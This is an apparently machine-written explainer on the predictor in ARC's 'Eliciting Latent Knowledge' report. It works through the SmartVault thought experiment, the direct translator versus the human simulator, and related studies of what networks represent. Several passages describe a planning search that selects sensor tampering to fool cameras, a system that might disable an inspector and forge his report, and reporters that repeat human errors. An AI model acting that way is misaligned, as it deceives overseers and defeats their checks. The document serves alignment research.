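# The predictor in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

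## What is the predictor, and what does it do in the SmartVault?

The predictor is a trained model that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will record if a given sequence of actions takes place. The term is used in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu built a thought experiment around such a model in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. The model forecasts only what the sensors record, but to do so correctly it may have to work out things they miss, such as that somebody has tampered with a camera. A model's latent knowledge is what it has worked out about the world and uses internally but does not show in its ordinary output. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report that knowledge.

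In the thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. It has a vast array of sensors and actuators, the devices through which it can act, and these can work together in complicated ways to stop even very sophisticated robberies. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, and so builds an AI system to do it. Christiano and colleagues call the scenario a simplified caricature, and chose it because they expect the same difficulty to arise in real situations once AI systems make important decisions by means that people cannot follow.

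### The planning loop

The SmartVault AI uses model-based reinforcement learning, which here means that it chooses actions by consulting a learned model of their consequences, called the predictor. The predictor takes in the camera footage so far and one sequence of actions that the vault could carry out, and it outputs a probability distribution over the videos the camera might record next. This distribution is too large to write out in full (the report's example has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible videos), so a working system would draw samples from it or use some other approximation.

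The developers next need a way to judge whether the forecast video shows a good outcome. Many action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the video and say whether the diamond looks safe. The developers collect many of these judgments and train another model to imitate them. This model then scores forecasts without a person watching each one.

The remaining part is a search over action sequences. For each candidate sequence, the predictor forecasts the footage and the judgment model scores that forecast. The search keeps the sequence with the best score, and the actuators carry it out. In symbols, the search looks for the *a* that maximizes J(P(*o*, *a*)), where *o* is the footage so far, *a* is a candidate sequence, P is the predictor and J is the judgment model.

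Eliciting Latent Knowledge simplifies the SmartVault's planning in two ways. The vault commits to all its actions at once, whereas a real system would act, observe the result and plan again. It also chooses those actions by a brute-force search through every option. A more practical design might use additional learned models to propose promising actions or estimate how well a half-finished plan is going, and those models would have latent knowledge of their own. Christiano and colleagues think neither simplification changes the basic picture.

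The predictor gets its abilities from training by gradient descent. The developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the predictor forecasts footage badly and low when it forecasts well, and an algorithm adjusts the predictor's parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss. Between its input and its forecast, the predictor computes many intermediate values, which make up its latent state. For example, a model may forecast the next frame of a video by working out where the objects are and how fast they are moving, as Christiano explains in a talk abstract on an event page hosted by Gerlach.

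An appendix to the report makes this concrete with a variational autoencoder, a standard kind of model that passes everything through a vector of numbers, *z*. Here *z* is the latent state. One part of the model estimates *z* from the earlier footage and the actions, which gives a distribution p(*z*). Another part estimates *z* with the later footage in view as well, which gives q(*z*). A decoder turns *z* into a forecast of the later footage. In its standard form, the loss for such a model is

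loss = KL( q(*z*) ‖ p(*z*) ) − E[ log p(later footage | *z*) ]

where the average E runs over values of *z* drawn from q. The KL term measures how far the model's expectation beforehand lies from its interpretation afterwards. The other term grows when the decoder gives a low probability to the footage that the camera in fact recorded. No term in this loss concerns the diamond itself, or whether the owner will like the result.

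### How the search comes to select tampering

Sensor tampering is any event that makes the sensors show something other than what is happening. A complicated plan might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. In a retelling on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens.

The planning loop can choose actions that fool the camera even when the predictor is accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one action sequence bars the doors, and the predictor gives a 90 per cent chance of footage showing the diamond on its pedestal, because a robber sometimes gets through. In another sequence, the robber takes the diamond but a photograph covers the lens, and the chance of the same footage is 99 per cent. Both forecasts are correct. The judgment model scores only the footage, so it rates the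 photograph as highly as the real diamond, just as a person watching the video would. The search therefore picks the sequence with the photograph, because it is more likely to produce that footage.

Here the predictor forecast the footage accurately, the judgment model imitated human verdicts accurately, and the search maximised the score. None of this required an aim to deceive anyone. The problem arises because the score depends on the footage, while the owner cares about the room. A better predictor does not help and may well make things worse, because a model too weak to foresee that the photograph would work would give the search little reason to choose it.

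The danger therefore comes from the loop, not from forecasting itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which starts from the same kind of predictor, accepts that planning directly with it would probably require some access to its latent knowledge. But it also points out that planning is only one of many ways to use such a model.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible for the owner to install many cameras that watch one another, employ more attentive evaluators, or send a person to inspect the vault and write a report. But they will not rely on these precautions, because a system capable of sufficiently complex plans might defeat all the sensors together. In the worst case, it could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself. They also dislike the idea of people continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. People could instead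 refuse to build any AI that selects plans nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems may be very effective, which would give somebody strong reasons to build one anyway.

### The predictor and its neighbours

The evaluators want instead to ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" about each forecast and get an answer based on what the predictor has worked out. They could then reject any plan for which the answer was no, even if the video looked perfect and they did not understand how the tampering worked.

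The reporter answers questions. It is a second "head" on the predictor, an added output that shares the predictor's internal computation but produces answers instead of video. The developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the right answer. Most of the report deals with whether the reporter will then translate what the predictor has inferred or merely give the answers a person watching the video would believe. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

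To reason about that mapping, Christiano and colleagues often assume that both the predictor and the human think with a Bayesian network. This is a graph of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. The assumption gives them a definite case on which to test proposals, though they do not expect a real predictor to be structured so neatly.

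The parts divide up as follows.

| Part | Takes in | Gives out | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Footage so far and a proposed action sequence | Forecast of later footage | Training on recorded footage and actions |
| Judgment model | Forecast footage | A score | Training on human verdicts |
| Search | Candidate action sequences and their scores | The best-scoring sequence | A planning algorithm, perhaps with learned parts |
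| Reporter | The predictor's latent state and a question | An answer in ordinary language | Training on questions people can answer confidently |
| SmartVault AI as a whole | Live footage | Actions by the actuators | Predictor, judgment model and search combined |

Some later explainers describe the predictor as acting as well as forecasting. AISafety.info's *How is the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trying to solve Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)?*, for example, introduces it as an AI agent that forecasts the state of the world and "then performs some actions". In the report, the predictor only takes a proposed sequence of actions as input and returns a forecast, which is the same whether or not the actions are carried out. ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* keeps to this, restating the scenario with a diamond, some cameras and a machine learning system that is excellent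 at predicting what the cameras will see.

Readers can easily confuse the predictor with the part of the system that chooses actions, since the report sometimes describes "the SmartVault" as making the predictions. The distinction matters because if the predictor chose the actions, tampering would look like its own plan and the reassuring footage like a lie. In the report's set-up, the predictor accurately forecasts a misleading video, and the open question is how to extract the rest of what the model has computed.

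### The general problem

Although the diamond and the camera carry most of the exposition, the formal statement of ELK mentions neither. It begins with what Christiano and colleagues call an unaligned benchmark, an ordinary AI system trained with no provision for answering questions about what it has worked out. The benchmark consists of

- an architecture M with adjustable parameters θ,
- a loss L(M) to minimise, and
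- an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters with a low loss.

For the SmartVault predictor, M turns footage and actions into a forecast, L penalises bad forecasts, and the algorithm is gradient descent. L could instead reward a model for predicting the labels people give to images, or for doing well at a task in a real environment.

A solution must supply a modified architecture, M⁺, that has the same inputs and outputs as M but can also answer a question Q in natural language after producing everything else. It must also include a way to train M⁺ that uses a similar amount of computation to training M. The developers might train M⁺ from the start on a modified loss, or train M first and then fine-tune it to answer questions.

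The finished model must meet three requirements. It must run in about the same time as the benchmark. When nobody asks it a question, it must do about as well as the benchmark on the original loss. When somebody does, it must not give an answer A if it unambiguously "knows" that another answer A′ is better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* puts "knows" in quotation marks and has no formal definition of knowledge. It leaves the verdict to human judgment, arguing that existing proposals fail in cases where there is little room for dispute.

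Christiano and colleagues fear that effective planners will attract builders despite the risk. If so, builders would probably choose the plain predictor over a truthful version that ran far slower or forecast far worse. The tests on speed and performance therefore rule out any method that makes the predictor easy to question by making it stupid.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge states its problem in general terms but spends a hundred pages on a model that predicts video. Christiano and colleagues say only that a generative model, one that learns to produce data such as footage, is the "cleanest and simplest case". The rest of the report suggests two reasons. First, the questions concern plain facts about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, so nobody has to settle what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". Second, separate parts of the system make predictions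 and choose actions, so one can study what a model has worked out without also studying its motives. They treat models that do further learning or planning internally as a harder extension, to take up once the basic case has a solution.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge says in a footnote that its problem statement applies almost word for word to model-free reinforcement learning agents, and to any other system trained by gradient descent that has picked up knowledge useful for lowering its loss. A model-free agent learns which actions earn reward without using an explicit model of the world to forecast their results. Astral Codex Ten's retelling in effect describes such an agent, with no separate predictor and no search over forecasts. A security AI plays through millions of simulated burglaries, and human observers reward it whenever the camera shows the diamond at the end. The AI can learn to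 tamper during training, because a run that fools the observers earns the same reward as a run that saves the diamond. There is no forecast video to inspect beforehand, and the reporter would have to draw its answers from the agent's own internal state.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a formal treatment of the problem, also uses an agent. In one example, the developers want to know whether the sun is shining, which they have not measured. The agent sees only weather reports, from which it may be able to guess. The paper uses "latent" for what is hidden from the people asking the questions, whether or not it is also hidden from the agent. A predictor's latent state, by contrast, is a set of values inside the model.

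## Why would the predictor know things its forecasts do not show?

Christiano and colleagues base their argument on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose a complicated series of actions ends in sensor tampering, and the predictor still forecasts the later footage correctly. After the tampering, the camera no longer shows the room, so a model that predicted footage as if the camera still worked would get it wrong. Something in the predictor's internal computation must therefore depend on whether the tampering happens, even though the forecast itself may be an ordinary picture of a diamond on a pedestal.

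### Working out the scene, then the footage

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages. It first figures out what is going on in the building and what the actions will do there, then uses this to predict the video the camera would record. The reporter branches off between the two stages.

The Bayesian network gives this picture a definite form. Some of its nodes stand for the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage. The others can stand for anything from "Is the diamond in the room?" to the voltage on a particular wire. To make a forecast, the model

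1. fixes the earlier footage and the actions at their known values,
2. infers a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, which gives the probability of every combination of their values, and
3. outputs only the part of that distribution that concerns the later footage.

If the model expects to see a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the joint distribution at step 2 must include the tampering, which step 3 then discards. Step 2 also takes most of the computation. Simulating such a network forwards is easy, by choosing a value for each node in turn from the top down, but working backwards from an observation to its best explanation can be very hard, and a realistic predictor would have to approximate.

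The network is only a test case. A predictor could work this way, so a method of questioning predictors must handle it to work in the worst case. But the test case is not evidence that real predictors represent tampering, since a patchwork of heuristics might forecast familiar cases well without representing it.

### Two plans with the same forecast

A forecast of what the camera will show can leave out whether the diamond has been stolen. In an invented example, Plan A guards the diamond and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Plan B lets a robber take the diamond and replaces the live feed with a loop of old footage, which works 95 per cent of the time. If either plan fails, the camera shows an empty pedestal, so the forecast for both plans is a 95 per cent chance that the camera shows the diamond.

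| Probability of | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond on screen | 95% | 95% |
| Feed looped | 0% | 95% |
| Diamond in the room | 95% | 0% |

The probability of seeing the diamond is

P(on screen) = P(looped) + P(not looped) × P(in the room, given not looped)

which comes to 0 + 1 × 0.95 for plan A and 0.95 + 0.05 × 0 for plan B. The predictor outputs only the first row of the table, so the SmartVault's search has no reason to prefer plan A.

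The predictor has to distinguish the two plans because they lead to different footage at other times. If it made only these two forecasts, it could store "95 per cent" for both. But suppose the device that loops the feed runs on a battery that dies after an hour. In the second hour, there is still a 95 per cent chance of a diamond on screen under plan A, while under plan B the screen shows an empty pedestal. A model that treated the plans as equivalent would get the second hour wrong. The more varied the plans and the longer the footage in training, the more errors such shortcuts cause.

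The argument is stronger for some facts than for others. While the loop is running, the footage is the same whether or not the diamond is in the room. To forecast that footage, the predictor has to work out that the feed is looped, but it could lose track of the diamond without forecasting any worse, at least until the battery dies or a second camera shows the pedestal. The owner may only need to know that the feed is looped, since that is reason enough to reject the plan.

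### The variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder from the previous section is a version of the two-stage picture that developers could train. Its p(*z*) is a foresight distribution, formed before the later footage arrives, and its q(*z*) is a hindsight distribution, formed afterwards. Lowering the standard loss raises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the true footage. If that footage comes from a looped feed, training favours a *z* that records the loop and a foresight distribution that predicts it.

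Christiano and colleagues say they use this standard bound, but their pseudocode differs from it in two ways. It samples *z* from the foresight distribution instead of the hindsight distribution, and it reverses the KL term to KL(p ‖ q). The result is still a lower bound, but a poor one for training the hindsight distribution, which now appears only in the KL term. That term is zero when the two distributions match, so training pushes the hindsight distribution to ignore the later footage. The differences are probably a mistake, because their explanation in words says the model uses the footage to interpret what actually happened.

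In training, the reporter answers a question about a hindsight sample of *z*, and a person who has seen the same footage judges the answer. During planning, nobody has carried out the plan yet, so there is no later footage and the samples have to come from foresight. Each sample represents a way the plan might turn out. An evaluator could draw a hundred samples for plan B, ask the reporter the same questions about each, and count the answers. An honest reporter would answer that the feed is looped in about 95 of them and that the diamond is in the room in none.

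This change of source does no harm if the two kinds of sample are alike. They are alike in a perfectly trained model, because averaging the hindsight distributions over all the footage that might follow gives the foresight distribution. In a real model they would match only roughly, and probably least well for unusual plans, which a powerful search is likely to find.

### When does a model count as knowing something?

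In place of a formal definition of knowledge, Christiano and colleagues list informal signs of it. Suppose a model gives answer A when A′ is correct. They would take the following, together, as strong evidence that it knew better:

- The question is plainly about a fact in the outside world, and A and A′ are very different answers.
- The fact has observable effects, which the person asking roughly understands.
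- The model understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases.
- The fact matters to the loss, so that the best output would have been different if the fact had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking is part of the cause of the model's low loss.
- In the case at hand, because of that same feature, the model's output earns a much lower loss than it would have if A had been true.

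The argument depends mostly on the feature that tracks tampering. A large network computes so many values that some will correlate with tampering by accident, but if a correlation helps lower the loss, the network is using it. In plan B, the feature might be a value that is high when the feed is looped and that makes the network forecast old footage instead of the live room.

The list is not conclusive, because Christiano and colleagues can imagine a case that meets every condition even though the model does not really know. *ELK Thought Dump*, a forum post written in response, suggests that a solution may need a proper definition of knowledge and borrows one from the philosopher Robert Nozick. On his account, somebody knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true.

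The post interprets "would" in terms of conditional probability. In its example, a predictor sees the first domino in a row fall and correctly expects the last one to fall too. If somebody reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so a test based on intervention would wrongly count it as not knowing. With conditional probabilities, the test is whether a fact correlates highly with the reporter's answer about it. This is simpler, but it no longer requires the forecast to depend on the predictor's tracking of the fact. The post also warns that a correlation found in training may not hold once the system is in use.

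### Facts that leave no trace

Training does not reward the predictor for representing a fact that never affects an observation. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a copy that no sensor can ever distinguish from the original. A predictor that represents the swap and one that does not will make the same forecasts and have the same loss. The predictor might still represent the swap, perhaps because it tracks all objects in the same way and an exception would add complexity, but accurate forecasts would not show that it does.

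The same limit applies to a mathematical result that seems at first to support the argument. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They assume a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent can always see the current state. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* successive parts, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible, then its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ with

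|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.03 when *n* is 501.

The proof derives the estimate from a series of choices the agent makes between two goals. In each case, the agent must try an action many times, and its first move commits it to the goal that at most *k* of the tries lead to a chosen state or the goal that more than *k* do. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so the value of *k* at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the action leads to that state. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

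They also proved that nobody could recover even a partial model of the environment from the choices of an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action.

The theorem assumes agents that see everything, so it does not settle the question about cameras. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that receive only observations. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals are still about the true states and the agent's success therefore depends on things it cannot see. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The predictor is in much the same position, since its loss depends only on footage.

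### Do trained networks represent what they cannot see?

The most direct evidence comes from small networks trained on data whose hidden causes the experimenters know. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. An ideal observer would keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then seeing the symbol *x* changes it to

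η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting *x*, and **1** is a column of ones. Dividing by the term on the right makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol without giving them the hidden states. The researchers then used linear regression to look for the belief states in the networks' activations, the values a network computes internally. For a process with three hidden states, the theory predicts a fractal pattern of belief states, and the researchers found that pattern in the final layer. The pattern also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and checked it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

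Another of their processes is closer to the two plans. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The forecast for the second bit is the same whatever the first was, but the network must remember the first to predict the third. Similarly, plans A and B produce matching forecasts until the battery dies. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that its current forecast did not show.

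These systems were very small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues found that networks with lower loss represented the belief states more accurately, but they did not test whether the networks use these representations to update their beliefs. In terms of the criteria for knowledge, they showed that a feature tracks the hidden fact, but not that this tracking causes the low loss. Accurate prediction also does not determine how a network represents the information. In the three-bit process, the information was spread across several layers and could not be read from any single one. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

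Later work has extended and qualified this finding. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, alters the ideal updating process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests six full-sized open-source language models on sequences from 40 hidden Markov models that were not part of their training. After enough of a sequence, a linear readout could recover the belief state from the activations. The researchers chose processes that the models predicted almost optimally, so the result concerns what models represent when they predict well, not how often they do so.

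Some evidence also supports the two-stage picture. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a finding from the same year that transformers trained on constrained random walks first compute a summary of the state of the world and then turn it into a forecast. The summary is shared between variants of the task. Ordinary prose is harder to study because nobody knows its true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a method in which experimenters steer one language model through eight known states as it writes. This gives every word fragment a hidden label that they can use to test another model.

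### Good forecasts without the mechanics

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give the main evidence on the other side. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It forecast the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, to test whether its predictions would follow Newton's law. When they fitted formulas to its predictions for five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, none of them Newton's. They got the correct law every time from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

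Part of this failure arises because a planet's own mass, which the force depends on, has very little effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Learning to predict paths therefore did little to make the network infer the mass. This can't explain all of the failure, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance to the sun, which follows directly from the positions in the input.

However, the argument about tampering only requires the predictor to represent what is happening in a particular case, such as a looped feed. It doesn't require a compact general theory of why, like Newton's law. In a second, more relevant experiment, Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to output the board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks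 had recovered "enough of" the board to work out which moves could come next.

This result need not contradict the three-bit experiment, in which the network kept more information than its next forecast required, because the two tests measure different things. Shai and colleagues looked for information that a regression could find in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task from little data. A network can encode the board's state without generalising from it, and *Beliefs in feedback* recounts earlier work that recovered the board from the activations of an Othello-playing transformer. Vafa and colleagues add that being able to read several quantities from a network's activations is not enough to show which of them the network uses.

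A reporter would face both problems. It reads the predictor's internal values, as the regression does, so those values have to contain the information. It also has to learn from the limited set of cases that people understand and then answer correctly about cases they do not. This second requirement is much closer to the test that the orbit and Othello networks failed.

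## What makes the predictor's knowledge hard to extract?

Even if the predictor's latent state contains the fact that somebody will loop the camera feed, the reporter, which is the predictor's second output, still has to learn to state it from cases that people can judge. Christiano and colleagues suggest producing such cases by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and any tampering is obvious.

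The developers hope that the reporter will then answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. But two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training.

The direct translator converts the predictor's latent state into human concepts. Suppose a person describes the diamond as inside the SmartVault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in space. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and checks which of the three descriptions fits, without needing the forecast footage.

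The human simulator takes only the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast footage from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. It needs a model of how people reason, but it doesn't need to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

If people judge every training case correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. If people make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume error-free labels because they see several ways to reduce errors and because the problem remains without them. Once the vault's search can find plans that fool people, the direct translator reports the tampering, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the reporter is a human simulator, the search favors tampering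 as much as it did without a reporter.

### One action, two answers

In a numerical example from the report's appendix, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Averaged over a set of plans, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of the plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which looks innocuous but can corrupt neighbouring memory and so help to disable the camera. The predictor has learned this, but people have not.

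| Probability given X | Predictor | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 1% |
| Vault stops the robber | 1% | 1% |
| Diamond looks safe | about 50% | about 2% |

The direct translator reports a 49 per cent chance of tampering. The human simulator uses the predictor's 50 per cent chance of reassuring footage but explains that footage as a person would. To a person, tampering and a successful defence were equally likely beforehand, so each now has about a 50 per cent chance of being the explanation. The human simulator's overall figure for tampering is

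P_human(tampering | X, looks safe) × P_predictor(looks safe | X) ≈ 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

By the same calculation, it gives the diamond a 25 per cent chance of being safe, when the predictor's figure is 1 per cent.

The human simulator also gives a strangely low probability that both events happen. A person who thinks them independent gives both together a chance of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing by the 0.02 chance of reassuring footage gives 0.5 per cent, and multiplying by the predictor's 0.5 gives 0.25 per cent. (Christiano and colleagues print 0.5 per cent, apparently because they left out the last step.) If two events are independent and each has a 25 per cent chance, both happen about 6 per cent of the time. In the human simulator's answers the events almost exclude each other, because either one is enough to explain the footage, whereas the direct translator treats them as independent.

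Developers could look for this pattern across many plans and penalise a reporter that produces it. But a bad reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the pattern disappeared. It would need to know which way people are wrong about X, and running a huge predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation. A much smaller model might be enough, however. In the report's illustration, the smaller model is twice the size of the human's and the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's. Christiano and colleagues think a better consistency check might still favour the direct translator.

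### Concepts that do not line up

The human simulator goes wrong about X because people do not know what X does, so another approach is to use labelers who know more. The developers could have the person who devises the tampering also label the result. That person knows which software vulnerability the plan exploits, while an observer might not think to look for it. But a reporter could match these labels by checking every vulnerability a person could think of, and it would still miss an attack based on facts about transistors that no person knows.

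AI assistants could teach people those facts, but perhaps only with too much computation. Gradient descent may find a useful regularity with far less computation than explaining it to a person would take. Christiano and colleagues compare predicting how a protein folds with explaining why it folds that way.

A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, searches for the change to people's own model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The obstacle is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor's concepts do not correspond simply to human ones. The model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted it could forecast the footage but could not tell whether the diamond was still there.

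The usual example of a mismatch between human and model concepts is a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and a model that represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will be this neat. They worry more about a model whose beliefs are hard to separate from its habits of reasoning, or one that relies on many correlations that aren't organised into clear levels. They have little direct evidence for this. They mention that researchers could recognise only some of the structure inside the large language models of the time, but they also find it plausible that such models mostly use familiar concepts.

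### A very large predictor

If both reporters answer the training questions equally well, the developers can add a penalty to the loss that depends on how a reporter works. Training should then favor the reporter with the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity may fail to favor the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor is large. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator only has to say where each concept appears in the predictor, but this may take longer and longer definitions. To count the people in a room, for instance, it might have to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and from molecules to bodies. Restricting the reporter to a single question does not help if the definition for that question alone is longer than the human's model.

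A penalty on computation time has a better chance of favoring the translator over the human simulator. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about what is happening, while the human simulator has to reason from the footage. However, if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even a simple lookup may have to visit many of them. The human simulator's reasoning may also be fairly easy on the cases that people can label. Extremely hard inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, would give the translator no advantage because it couldn't make them either. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of training cases could make the translator faster than the human simulator.

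### The Game of Life

In an appendix, Eliciting Latent Knowledge works through the problem in John Conway's Game of Life, a world with exact rules. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

The people in this world observe only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts in terms of objects. One kind of object, called D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. Players of the Game of Life know it as a glider. People also use the catch-all categories "active" and "stable" for confusing patterns, and they expect an active region to emit a D on 2 per cent of steps.

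The predictor has learned the grid's true rules. Its latent state is a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid. The predictor discards every history whose counts disagree with the observations so far, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and uses the remaining histories to forecast later counts.

Suppose somebody asks whether there will be a D at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the five-cell pattern for a D and computes

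Σ P(*h*) × [the pattern appears in *h* at that place and time]

where the sum runs over all histories *h*, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The human simulator computes

Σ P(*h*) × P_human(a D is there | *c*(*h*))

where *c*(*h*) is the record of block counts that history *h* would produce. If two histories produce the same counts but only one contains the glider, the human simulator treats them alike.

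For a real glider, the translator is simpler than the human simulator because it only has to store five cells. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine objects made of more and more cells. The translator has to store the whole pattern and check each cell, so its length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells, *n*. They assume that people's rules about objects grow more slowly, and that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger. As an invented example, suppose the translator needs *n* units of storage and computation and the human simulator needs 1,000√*n*. The two are equal at a million cells, but at 100 million the translator needs ten times as much. The result depends on the assumed growth rates, so the example describes a possible predictor but doesn't show that it is likely.

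Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued that if the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, ELK is intractable. Christiano replied that the translator may grow without limit as the predictor grows, but need not be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. For example, it might always need 0.1 per cent as much computation as the predictor. He hoped that if a model knows only what it uses to lower its loss, translating that knowledge should require no more computation than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends on the human's model.

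The Game of Life fits this reply on running time, because the predictor has to compute every cell anyway and checking for a pattern adds little. Training could still produce the wrong reporter, because the translator has to use less computation than the human simulator, and using little compared with the predictor does not ensure that. The reply also covers only facts the predictor uses. A question that needs a long further calculation could take more computation.

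### A simple predictor with very many parts

The developers could also penalise a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with. The translator depends on the internal structure of one particular predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor with a different structure. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

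A good translator reveals a lot about the predictor. Some parameters then help describe both, so describing the two together may take little more information than describing the predictor alone.

A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a few of the predictor's variables at random. If they are as expected, it answers as the human simulator would. Otherwise it answers with nonsense, so it works with only one predictor.

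Memorising the predictor adds a lot to a reporter's description only if the predictor itself has a long description. Let *p*, *t* and *h* be the description lengths of the predictor, the translator and the human simulator. The memorising reporter has length of about *h* + *p*, and the predictor then needs no further description. The translator's total is at least *t*, because any part of the predictor it does not reveal must be described separately. The memorising reporter therefore has the shorter total whenever *t* is greater than *h* + *p*. With the invented values *p* = 3, *h* = 4 and *t* = 10, its total is about 7 and the translator's is at least 10.

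A predictor like the one in the Game of Life fits this description, because a few rules govern a huge number of cells. A realistic predictor would also have to describe how its world starts out, including the people in it, which could take a lot of information. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, since the human simulator captures the facts about people as well as the translator does, but they do not consider the question settled.

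### The order of computation

The predictor computes its forecast last, so a reporter that uses the forecast is suspicious, because the direct translator could have read the answer from earlier steps. The developers could penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads, as well as for its own computation.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens, but the human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe.

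The penalty fails when the order is reversed. In the report's counterexample, a skilled robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter can save time with the rule "stop as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or people are sure to think so". If this rule ever helps in training, the penalty rewards it, even though it gives the wrong answer in this case.

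This reporter's computation includes a search for the truth, which Christiano and colleagues find encouraging. If training ensured that every bad reporter contained a direct translator, developers might be able to separate the translator from the reporter's shortcuts.

### Structures that defeat other remedies

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new approaches in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, according to its *ELK prize results*. Its replies describe several more ways a predictor's structure could cause trouble.

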